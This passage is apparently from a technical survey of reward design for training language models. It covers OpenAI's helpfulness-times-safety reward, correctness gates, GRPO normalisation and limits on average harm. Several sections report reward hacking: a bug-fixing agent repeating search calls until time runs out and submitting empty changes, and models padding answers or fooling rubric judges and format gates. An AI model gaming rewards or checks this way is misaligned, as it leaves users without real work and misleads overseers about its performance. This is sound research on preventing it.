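The saturating rule in the previous section amounts to using $\log(h \cdot s)$ as the reward, if the two scores are treated as probabilities. The logarithm preserves order, so best-of-n picks the same answer under this rule as under the product $h \cdot s$, but the two rules have very different optimal policies.

The product's reward always lies between 0 and 1, so it can lower the odds of one answer against another by a factor of at most $\exp(1/\beta)$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 2.7 at $\beta = 1$. With the logarithm as the reward instead, an answer's reward falls towards minus infinity as its safety score approaches zero, and its probability under the ideal policy falls to zero at any $\beta$.

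In practice the product's limit is lower, because the best available answer rarely scores 1. Suppose a cleverly worded prompt leads the reference policy to give a dangerous answer 90% of the time and the partial answer 10%. The dangerous answer has a safety score of zero, and the partial answer gets its usual reward of 0.42. At $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy still gives the dangerous answer 12% of the time under the product, but never gives it under the logarithm.

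The two rules also reward different improvements. Each row of the table shows how many times as likely the answer becomes at $\beta = 0.1$ when one score is doubled.

| Change to the answer | Product | Logarithm of the product |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 0.45 to 0.90, safety 0.1 | 1.6 | 1,024 |
| Helpfulness 0.45 to 0.90, safety 1.0 | 90 | 1,024 |
| Safety 0.01 to 0.02, helpfulness 0.9 | 1.09 | 1,024 |
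| Safety 0.5 to 1.0, helpfulness 0.9 | 90 | 1,024 |

In the first two rows, making an answer more helpful raises the logarithm by the same amount whether the answer is dangerous or safe, because the logarithm has no interaction between helpfulness and safety. The product rises very little when the answer is dangerous. If every answer the model is likely to give is unsafe, training on the logarithm pushes it towards the most helpful of them, unless the safety scores are low enough to prevent that.

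The third row shows the danger of grader errors. No grader can reliably distinguish a safety score of 0.01 from 0.02, yet the logarithm turns that difference into a factor of 1,024. A good answer that mistakenly gets a zero would be suppressed completely. Developers who use the logarithm would need to set a lowest allowed score, which again limits how far the rule can suppress an answer.

### What OpenAI discloses about the penalty

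None of these percentages come from OpenAI. In the paper, OpenAI doesn't specify a KL penalty, a value of $\beta$ or a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it justifies the product informally, on the grounds that only an answer that is both helpful and safe can earn a high reward. The four-answer example therefore shows what the product would encourage under the standard penalised objective, which OpenAI may or may not have used.

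If OpenAI used no penalty, the choice between the product and its logarithm would matter less, because both are highest for the same answer. The two rewards could still produce different models if training stopped before converging.

### The controlled pair, and o3 against GPT-5

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The first pair was a controlled comparison, with both models trained using a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. One had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, but they had the same architecture, pretraining data and amount of safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These models differ in many ways besides their safety training, including general ability.

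The test set had about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model sorted the prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on malicious ones. The one setback was a small drop in safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 Thinking was both safer and more helpful than o3 on all three kinds of prompt. Its safety was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 higher on malicious ones.

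A second grader, which didn't see the policy, rated how harmful the unsafe answers were. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's failures were milder. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers could do moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on these prompts, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. One would expect a graded safety score to make failures milder, because it scores a minor violation higher than a severe one, whereas a reward for correctly refusing or complying doesn't distinguish between the two.

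Yuan and colleagues also had people compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which answer and used their own judgement of safety. The last column shows how often they found a model's answer more helpful than the other model's. Ties count for neither model.

| Model | Answers rated safe | More helpful |
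|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The share of answers that reviewers rated as clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. Reviewers also favoured the safe-completion models' answers for their balance between helping and avoiding harm. These ratings are probably the strongest evidence in the paper, because they don't depend on OpenAI's own policy or automatic graders.

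### What the experiment doesn't isolate

The two models in the controlled pair differ in more than the use of the product, because OpenAI also changed the supervised training that comes before reinforcement learning. In both versions, OpenAI showed a model the written policy, recorded its reasoning and answer, and then trained on those without the policy in the prompt. For refusal training, the instructions told the model to choose between complying and refusing. For safe completions, they offered three choices: a direct answer, high-level guidance that stays within the policy, or a refusal with alternatives. A model could have learned much of the new behaviour at this stage, before reinforcement learning began.

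The new definition of helpfulness may also matter more than the multiplication. The paper doesn't test this. Doing so would require training a third model with the same supervised stage and the same two scores, but adding the scores instead of multiplying them.

The helpfulness ratings also need careful interpretation because they cover only safe answers. Suppose a model gives 60 safe answers with an average rating of 3.5 and 40 unsafe ones. If training turns those 40 into safe partial answers rated 2.5, the average falls to 3.1 even though the model has improved. This measure can therefore understate the benefit of becoming safer. On malicious prompts, though, it favours the new method, because the scale gives a flat refusal 1, a refusal with safety advice 2 and an answer with useful alternatives 3. A model trained to offer alternatives therefore gains a point or two almost by definition.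 The human reviewers' preference suggests that the gain in helpfulness isn't only due to the scale.

### Outside tests

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same product as a test score. It contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, and multiplies helpfulness by a safety score of 0 or 1. GPT-5.4, a successor to GPT-5, ranked first of 20 models with an average of 0.56, and the next two scored 0.50. A model trained on a similar product should do well on this measure, so the ranking is only modest support for the method. The lead is also small for a test with automatic graders. On dual-use prompts, the harm grader differed from human raters by an average of 0.78 points on a 0-to-3 scale.

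Their other findings raise doubts about high-level answers, one of the three choices that OpenAI taught in the supervised stage. Averaged over all the models, 58% of high-level answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe, slightly more than the 52% for direct answers. An answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal a weak point or explain a useful mechanism. When models first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that, only 19% of answers were unsafe. (Models may choose high-level answers for the riskiest prompts, which would exaggerate the contrast.)

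Uppaal and colleagues then took the dual-use prompts that a model had answered unsafely and asked the same model how a model should respond to them. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal, so it could identify the risk but hadn't acted on it when answering. Safety also varied with small changes of wording. Across all models, only 53% of dual-use prompts got safe answers to all five phrasings, so judging the answer hasn't removed the brittleness that OpenAI criticised in o3.

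A test on images gives much worse results. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) showed models pictures of harmful requests written as text and asked for a description. GPT-4.1 refused 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 3%. But a safe completion had to describe the picture, warn about the harmful request and avoid repeating it, and GPT-5 did all three only 2% of the time. The three GPT-5 models averaged 7.9%, and the best of the 18 models tested was GPT-5 Nano at 12.9%. The definition is strict, since repeating a dangerous question is far less harmful than answering it. The result is therefore better evidence of GPT-5's reluctance to refuse than of how much dangerous information it gives out.

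The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders and judged 63 of GPT-5's 120 answers harmful, Futurism reported. GPT-5 listed methods of self-harm and helped with a fictional suicide note, while GPT-4o refused both requests. The group blamed safe completions and said they prevented unsafe answers less well than refusals had, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). The examples fit that explanation, because a model that looks for a permissible way to help will sometimes help when it should have refused. However, the two models differ in much more than safety training, and the prompts covered only a few topics. OpenAI had already updated the default model when the complaint appeared in mid-October. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the update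 cut undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a later model in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with over 90% for the best systems, and responded correctly to 99% of safe prompts. Counting refusals may undervalue harmless partial answers. But SecureBio also found that, without the additional safeguards on OpenAI's servers, the model occasionally gave out potentially hazardous information, such as an analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations.

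### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI publishes a safety report, or system card, with each major model. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI states that all GPT-5 models use safe completions. The label has since become more prominent. The main safety tests appear under "Disallowed Content" in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), but under "Safe Completions" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which also extends the idea to agents' actions.

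That doesn't establish that OpenAI still multiplies the two scores. The main measure in the Astra card, the *safe completion rate*, is the share of cases in which the policy allows the model's response and actions. A flat refusal counts as a safe completion, so OpenAI measures needless refusals separately. On dual-use biology prompts, Astra's safety score was 0.970, up from 0.911 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the share of benign biology prompts without a needless refusal fell from 0.989 to 0.978.

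OpenAI also trained Astra with stricter boundaries that it can switch on in high-risk settings, which resembles the older approach. OpenAI applies the stricter cybersecurity boundary to accounts it considers higher risk, and the model then refuses most dual-use requests that it would normally help with. Its decision therefore depends partly on who is asking, as well as on what the answer contains.

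## Paying secondary rewards only when the answer is correct

Developers of reasoning models and agents can often check the main result with a program, for example by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known one or by running tests on code. They usually also want a short answer, a tidy format or sensible use of a search tool, but these matter little if the result is wrong. If developers simply add the rewards together, a model can earn the secondary ones while failing the task. A *correctness gate* prevents this by giving a secondary reward only when the model succeeds at the main task.

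### Correctness and brevity

Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $b$ be 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one.

| Answer | $c + b$ | $2c + b$ | $c + c \cdot b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, wrong | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long, right | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Short, right | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is 1 for a short answer and 0 for a long one, then the plain sum $c + b$ gives a short wrong answer the same reward as a long right one. The gated reward $c + c \cdot b$ gives 2 to a short right answer, 1 to a long right answer and 0 to any wrong answer, so brevity matters only among right answers. The interaction between correctness and brevity is $2 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 1$. Because this isn't zero, the gate's tilt can't be split into one factor for correctness and another for brevity.

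Doubling the weight on correctness also breaks the tie, and it keeps the product of tilts. At $\beta = 0.1$, both $2c + b$ and the gate multiply the odds of a long right answer over a short wrong one by about 22,000. Among wrong answers, the weighted sum also multiplies the odds of a short one over a long one by about 22,000, while the gate leaves those odds unchanged. This difference can matter a lot during training, when the model still gets many problems wrong, but it hardly matters at the optimum, where wrong answers are rare under either rule.

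A gate also allows a large weight on the secondary reward. *StructReward* (2026) gives 0.25 for a right final answer and 0.75 for reasoning steps that match a reference solution, multiplied by the correctness of the answer. A wrong answer can score at most 0.10, for its format. Without the multiplication, a wrong answer with perfectly matching steps would score at least 0.85, while a right answer with no matching steps would score 0.35.

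### Why a larger weight may not be enough

Many of these developers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO. The model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets an *advantage*, its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

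Suppose a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time and writes 16 answers per group. About 44% of its groups will contain no right answer. In those groups $c$ is always zero, so a reward of $wc + vb$ reduces to $vb$, and $v$ cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The update therefore pushes the model towards short answers at full strength, whatever the two weights are. With the gate, all 16 rewards are zero, so they don't push the model towards short answers.

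An easier reward, such as one for brevity, tends to dominate early in training. One reason is that a model can learn to stop sooner on every problem, including those it can't solve, but gets evidence about correctness only when some of its answers are right and others wrong. If it needs long reasoning to solve hard problems, learning brevity first makes right answers even rarer.

Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA observed this order of learning in *GDPO* (2026). They trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on competition maths for 500 steps, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was close to its maximum after about 100 steps, while the correctness reward fell at first and recovered only later.

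### NVIDIA's comparison of weights and gates

To prioritise a harder reward $r_l$ over an easier one $r_k$, Liu and colleagues condition the easier one on a threshold $t$:

$$r_k \leftarrow \begin{cases} r_k & \text{if } r_l \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For maths, an answer therefore earns the length point only if it is both short enough and correct. They compared this gate with the ordinary length reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, using four different weights for length and keeping the weight for correctness at 1. They trained with both GRPO and their own variant, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. The table shows averages over five maths benchmarks, and "too long" means over 4,000 tokens.

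| Length reward | Weight | Accuracy, GRPO | Too long, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| Ungated | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Gated | 1 | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Gated | 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Before training, the model had an accuracy of 68.0% and exceeded the limit 54.2% of the time.

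Without the gate, the weight had little effect on length. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 left the share of long answers under GRPO at 0.9%, and only a weight of 0.25 made a visible difference. With the gate, the share rose each time the weight was reduced, from 10.7% to 14.6%, 17.1% and then 20.2%. A developer can therefore adjust a gated reward more predictably by changing the weight.

The evidence that the gate improves accuracy is weaker than Liu and colleagues suggest. At full weight under GRPO, the gated reward left average accuracy at 68.3% and made long answers about twelve times as common. On AIME, the hardest benchmark, GRPO scored 53.3% both with the gated reward at full weight and with the ungated reward at a weight of 0.25, but 29.2% of answers were too long with the gate and only 4.9% without it, so lowering the weight was the better choice. Accuracy on AIME was higher when they combined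 the gate with a lower weight (56.8%) or used it at full weight with GDPO (57.7%). The untrained model scored 55.4%, so training with the ungated reward made it worse at hard problems under both algorithms.

Some of the gate's advantage may come from allowing longer answers. It removes the length reward from every wrong answer, so training does little to shorten answers to problems the model often fails. One could separate this from the gate's other effects by lowering the weight of the ungated length reward until long answers were equally common under both rules, then comparing accuracy. Liu and colleagues stopped at 0.25. Their length figures also combine right and wrong answers, so we can't tell how many of the additional long answers were correct. The gaps between settings are often only one or two points, and each maths setting has a single reported result.

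Another experiment, on programming problems, gated the length reward on passing every test but did not gate the reward for running without errors. Under GDPO, adding the ungated reward cut the share of programs with errors on one benchmark from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the average share of tests passed fell on all four benchmarks, by at most 3.3 points. Under GRPO, the average share of tests passed rose on three of the four. Code has to run before it can pass a test, so rewarding error-free code conflicts with correctness much less than rewarding brevity does.

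### Group normalisation removes the height of a jump

With a fixed KL penalty, a jump of height $H$ in the reward shifts the ideal policy's log-odds by $H/\beta$. GRPO's normalisation removes $H$. Suppose a share $p$ of the group passes a gate and earns $H$, and the rest earn nothing. The mean is $pH$ and the standard deviation is $H\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the advantages are

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

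If a quarter of the answers pass, they get 1.73 and the others get −0.58, whether the reward for passing is 1 point or 100. Dividing by the standard deviation also acts like a change in $\beta$, as whitening did for Llama 2, so the shift that training aims for becomes $1/(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)})$, which depends on the fraction $p$ of answers that pass but not on the size of the reward.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with groups of two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. The total rewards in a group might be 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in all three cases. (These values are smaller than the formula above gives because Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation.) An answer that earns both rewards gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward.

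In larger groups with more than two reward levels, the height of a jump does affect the advantages. In a group with one answer of each kind from the first table, $c + c\cdot b$ gives the short right answer an advantage 1.21 higher than the long right one's. If correctness is worth 10 instead of 1, the difference shrinks to 0.19. But in a group of two long and two short answers that are all right, the difference is 2 with either weight. A high weight on correctness therefore weakens the incentive to be brief on problems that the model sometimes fails, but not on problems that it always solves.

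Some developers use this effect deliberately. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) gives each answer a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority of its group and −1 if it doesn't, then adjusts the majority answers' rewards by at most 0.05 for the quality of their reasoning. The adjustment is too small to rank a majority answer below a minority one. But when all the answers agree, the main reward is constant and the small adjustments become full-sized advantages, so the model can still learn from the group.

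Another option is to skip the division by the standard deviation, which preserves the size of the differences between rewards. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, the models averaged 29.3% accuracy and never produced the correct format. Ordinary GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct format, and GDPO reached 32.8% and 80.7%.

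GDPO normalises each reward within the group, adds the results with optional weights, and then normalises the sum across the whole batch. In the example with two answers, a gap of two rewards now gives advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, twice as large as those from a gap of one, so the difference between earning one reward and earning two is restored. The size of a jump within a single reward is still lost, because multiplying that reward by 100 also multiplies its standard deviation by 100. A developer who wants the jump to count for more has to raise the weight that GDPO applies after the first normalisation.

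Normalising each reward separately doesn't break the tie between short wrong answers and long right ones either. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All three totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO's would not be, but the second list is 1 minus the first, so its normalised values are the negatives of the first list's. With equal weights they cancel, and GDPO's advantages are also zero. If the two rewards are correctness and brevity, a gate breaks the tie by setting the brevity reward of wrong answers to zero.

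*Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly describes GDPO as a way to preserve detail in the training signal, not as a defence against reward hacking. Verma, whose search agent appears below, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines separate normalisation with special handling of serious violations, such as repetitive text or answers in the wrong language.

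### Too much searching and too little

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested what happens to tool use with and without a gate. The model they trained is itself a reward model. It reads two long answers to a question, can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and then picks the better answer. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \mathrm{sign}(R_{\text{EM}})\cdot\lambda\cdot R_{\text{tool}},$$

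where $R_{\text{EM}}$ is 1 if it picks the right answer and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{tool}}$ rewards choosing suitable tools, and $\lambda = 0.5$. The sign is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one, so tool use earns credit only when the judgement is correct.

When Hu and colleagues removed the tool reward, the model wrote shorter responses, avoided searching, judged from memory and performed noticeably worse. When they kept the tool reward but removed the gate, the model searched far too much, both in training and in evaluation. They suggest that it was earning substantial reward for suitable searches even when its judgement was wrong. Doubling $\lambda$ with the gate in place made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, so the exact weight seemed to matter less than whether the secondary reward depended on success.

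The ablation is informative because it changes only the reward, but Hu and colleagues don't say how many extra searches the ungated model made. The task also suits a gate unusually well. Unlike a model that has to write a correct program, one that chooses between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, so it often earns the tool reward even before training.

### Coding agents that never submit

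The incentive to ignore the main task grows with the number of steps. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software over up to 15 turns. The main reward had four levels: −2 for submitting nothing, −1 for submitting without changing the code, 0 for a change that failed the tests and 10 for a working fix. The model could also earn up to 0.4 per turn for correct formatting, a successful tool call and the choice of tool.

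Over 15 turns, those small rewards can add up to 6. Under a plain sum, an agent that makes harmless tool calls until time runs out could get $6 - 2 = 4$, while one that submits a failed fix after five turns could get only 2. The trained model learned this strategy, repeating a text-search command until it ran out of turns. Its total reward rose while the main reward fell. After 100 training steps, the share of attempts that ended in a submission had dropped from 47.6% to 1.4%.

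Sun and colleagues then withheld the turn-by-turn rewards unless the main reward passed a gate. Their formula and text are inconsistent about whether a failed fix could pass the gate, but their description of the ablation implies that it could. The share of attempts that ended in a submission rose to 93.8% after 75 steps, then fell to 80.6% after 100. At the peak, only 22.4% of attempts changed any code, so about 71% submitted no change. The share of bugs fixed stayed at 0.2% throughout.

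An agent that submits nothing gets −2, and one that submits an empty change gets −1, so the agents that submitted empty changes had learned to clear the easiest threshold. Models would probably behave similarly at any threshold that gives the full reward once crossed. Under NVIDIA's length reward, for example, a correct answer of 3,999 tokens gets the same reward as one of 400, so models have no incentive to go much below the limit. Liu and colleagues report how often answers exceed 4,000 tokens and how long the longest ones are, but not whether answers cluster just below 4,000. That clustering is predicted from the shape of the reward, and the closest direct evidence for it is the empty submissions.

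Sun and colleagues also varied the strictness of the gate. When the gate was always open, both submissions and code changes dropped to zero after 75 steps. Both improved more slowly when the gate opened only for a working fix than when it opened for any submission. The model fixed about one bug in 500, so the strictest gate almost never opened, and nearly all the learning under it came from the levels of the main reward.

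### Smooth gates

A gate can open gradually. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes a small search agent whose reward was the sum of five terms. The main term was F1, which measures how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1. The others rewarded answers grounded in retrieved text and penalised excessive, repeated or malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward rose to about 0.50 while accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Doubling the maximum length of the agent's output didn't prevent a second collapse.

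Verma's replacement multiplies the secondary terms, written here as $a$, by a function of F1:

$$R = f + f\,\sigma(f)\,a, \qquad f = \text{F1}.$$

The multiplier has no threshold: it is 0 at an F1 of 0, 0.05 at 0.1, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 at 1. Since $\sigma(f)$ only varies between 0.5 and 0.73, the rule is close to multiplying the secondary terms by F1, much as OpenAI multiplies helpfulness by safety.

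Verma's better argument for a smooth gate is that it gives a nearly right answer a little reward for good searching, whereas a hard gate gives it none. The agent then has a reason to search well before it can answer perfectly. Verma also argues that a hard gate makes the reward discontinuous and harder to optimise, but a jump in the reward doesn't stop GRPO from computing an update, because GRPO uses only the reward's value for each answer and never differentiates it.

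Most of the secondary terms are penalties, and gating removes them when F1 is zero, so a failed attempt can include any number of repeated searches without lowering its reward. The penalties apply in full when the answer is right. If $a$ fell to −2, a perfect answer would get $1 - 0.73 \times 2 = -0.46$, less than a wrong one. A developer using this formula has to keep the total penalty small enough that a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

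In Verma's ablations, a run without the gate did worse but did not collapse, while a run rewarded on F1 alone made excessive tool calls and collapsed around step 600. In OpenReward, rewarding the outcome alone also failed to teach sensible tool use, but there the model searched too little. Perhaps the results differ because a judge can guess between two answers without looking anything up, while an agent that has to name an obscure fact usually can't.

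These results come from one practitioner's runs, and Verma acknowledges their limits. Early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of 16 percentage points on a score near 50%. The best agent later averaged 30.8% in one evaluation and 23.1% in another, both with 500 questions per dataset, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. The evidence that the plain sum failed is more convincing than any estimate of how much the smooth gate improved accuracy.

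### When the gate stays closed

Verma warns that if correctness is close to zero on almost every attempt, the gate blocks all the secondary rewards and the agent again has nothing to learn from. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, all $G$ answers in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With 16 answers, this is 3% for a problem the model solves 20% of the time and 85% for one it solves 1% of the time.

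Changing the weights can't help, because GRPO removes any constant reward when it subtracts the mean. *RuACT* (2026) measured how often this happens when the rewards come from a rubric. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, 25% of question-criterion pairs were too hard for the model, and on another 36% its answers always met the criterion. Neither kind gives GRPO any contrast between answers. Some developers discard groups in which every answer gets the same reward, as in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). This avoids wasted updates but doesn't teach the model to solve the discarded problems.

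Verma suggests fine-tuning on worked examples first, giving partial credit for the main task, or starting with easier problems. *RuACT* instead puts the missing criterion into the prompt. For criteria that the model almost never met, this raised the success rate from 1% to 91% without any training, so the model could often meet them but didn't do so unprompted. The method then trains the model to give similar answers without this hint, but only when a hinted answer scores higher overall than all the unhinted ones. If the model can't fix a bug even with a hint, it would still need an easier task or a more capable model to learn from.

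### Exploiting the gating signal

A gate increases the reward for fooling the signal it depends on. Under $c + b$, fooling the correctness checker gains 1 point. Under $c + c\cdot b$, it gains 1 point for a long answer and 2 for a short one. An exact match with a known number is hard to fool, but developers often gate on checks that are easier to fool.

*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* has no reference answers and gates the extra reward on agreement with the majority. If most answers in a group share the same mistake, those wrong answers compete for the extra reward, while a correct minority answer gets −1. The paper acknowledges that agreement doesn't guarantee correctness.

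Format gates have a different weakness, which is that a model can produce the required format without meaningful content. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) counts the rewards for accuracy and confidence only if the answer has the right format, which reverses the usual order by putting the easy condition first. This makes sense when a program can't read the answer otherwise. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives a score of zero unless the output begins with a single non-empty block of reasoning. After measuring a defect, its developers had to make the gate reject blocks containing only "none", "n/a" and similar placeholders.

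Judge models are easier to fool than exact checks. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that trained models earned credit for criteria that stronger judges marked as unmet. Better judges reduced those errors but didn't fix gaps in the criteria. In one comparison, a trained model beat the model it started from when strong judges used the list of criteria, but lost to it when similar judges assessed the answers as a whole. The list rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised padding, factual errors and irrelevance. A gate built on such a list would let the same padded answers earn secondary rewards.

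Developers can add a second gate against a known exploit. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the whole reward by a series of yes-or-no checks, each aimed at a particular form of reward hacking, so failing any of them brings the reward to zero. It cites earlier veto rules of this kind, including one by Huang and colleagues from 2025. A weighted checklist can't reliably block an exploit because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, an answer can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. However, a single false alarm from a veto gives a good answer zero reward. And if every answer in a group uses an exploit that the checks detect, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has no better answer to reinforce.

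## Limits and minimums applied to averages rather than to single answers

Gates, vetoes and minimums of the kind described so far act on one answer at a time. A developer can also limit the policy's average score over many answers, or maximise the lowest of several averages. The formulas look almost the same, but they allow different behaviour. Suppose a harm score is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. If 95% of a model's answers score −0.1 and 5% score +1.9, the average is

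$$0.95\times(-0.1) + 0.05\times 1.9 = 0.$$

The model meets a limit of zero on average harm even though one in twenty of its answers is harmful. A gate that rejects every answer scoring above zero would catch all the harmful ones.

### A limit on average harm becomes a weighted sum

The problem is to maximise $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ subject to $\mathbb{E}[c] \le d$, where $r$ is helpfulness, $c$ is harm, and the averages are over all prompts and answers.

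1. Add a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for breaking the limit. The result is the *Lagrangian*, $L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)$. If a policy breaks the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes $L$ as low as one likes. If it meets the limit, the lowest value is the original objective. The problem is therefore $\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge0} L$.
2. Swap the order, to $\min_{\lambda\ge0}\max_\pi L$. This gives the same value under conditions discussed below.
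3. For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, and the rest is the ordinary penalised objective with reward $r - \lambda c$. Its solution is

$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\, c(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

4. Putting $\pi_\lambda$ back into $L$ leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone, $\lambda d + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)]$, whose slope is $d - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$. To minimise it, raise $\lambda$ while average harm is above the limit and lower it while average harm is below. The process stops when average harm equals $d$, or when $\lambda$ reaches zero because the limit costs nothing.

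So the product of tilts returns. The limit only determines the weight on harm, and the same weight applies to every prompt.

The four-answer example shows how a limit on the average differs from a limit on each answer. Both policies in the table maximise helpfulness with $\beta = 0.1$. One must have an average safety score of at least 0.7, which requires $\lambda \approx 1.07$, while the other may only give answers that each score at least 0.7 on safety.

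| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Limit on the average | Limit on every answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.90 | 0.10 | 3% | 0% |
| Borderline | 0.85 | 0.20 | 5% | 0% |
| Partial | 0.60 | 0.70 | 80% | 99.3% |
| Refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 13% | 0.7% |

When the limit applies to the average, the refusals are safer than the limit requires, so the model can give unsafe answers 7% of the time and still meet it. When the average covers many prompts, very safe answers to cooking questions can offset harmful answers to questions about weapons.

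Limits on averages have one advantage over thresholds on single answers. For a given $\lambda$, a prompt offset in the harm model leaves $\pi_\lambda$ unchanged. Offsets affect the result only by shifting average harm, so together they act like a single change in $d$.

### The lowest of several averages

Now suppose there are several reward terms and the aim is to maximise $\min_i \mathbb{E}[r_i] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. A weighted average of some numbers is never below the smallest of them, and equals it when all the weight is on that one. So

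$$\max_\pi \min_i \mathbb{E}[r_i] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \max_\pi \min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. The minimax theorem allows the same swap as before. For fixed weights, the inner problem is an ordinary weighted sum, so the ideal policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\prod_i\exp(w_i r_i/\beta)$ after rescaling. The best weights are the ones that make this policy's objective as low as possible, and only terms tied for the lowest average get a positive weight.

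In the four-answer example, average helpfulness and average safety are equal when helpfulness gets about 51% of the weight. The policy then gives full instructions 13% of the time, the borderline answer 16%, the partial answer 53% and a refusal 18%, almost the same as under the plain average. With the minimum taken for each answer, the policy gave the partial answer 97% of the time.

Maximising the lowest average doesn't favour balanced answers. A policy that gives full instructions half the time and refuses the other half averages 0.50 for helpfulness and 0.55 for safety, although every answer scores only 0.10 on one of the two. Its lowest average is 0.50, which beats the 0.45 of a policy that always gives the weaker partial answer, scoring 0.45 on both.

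### When the swap is valid

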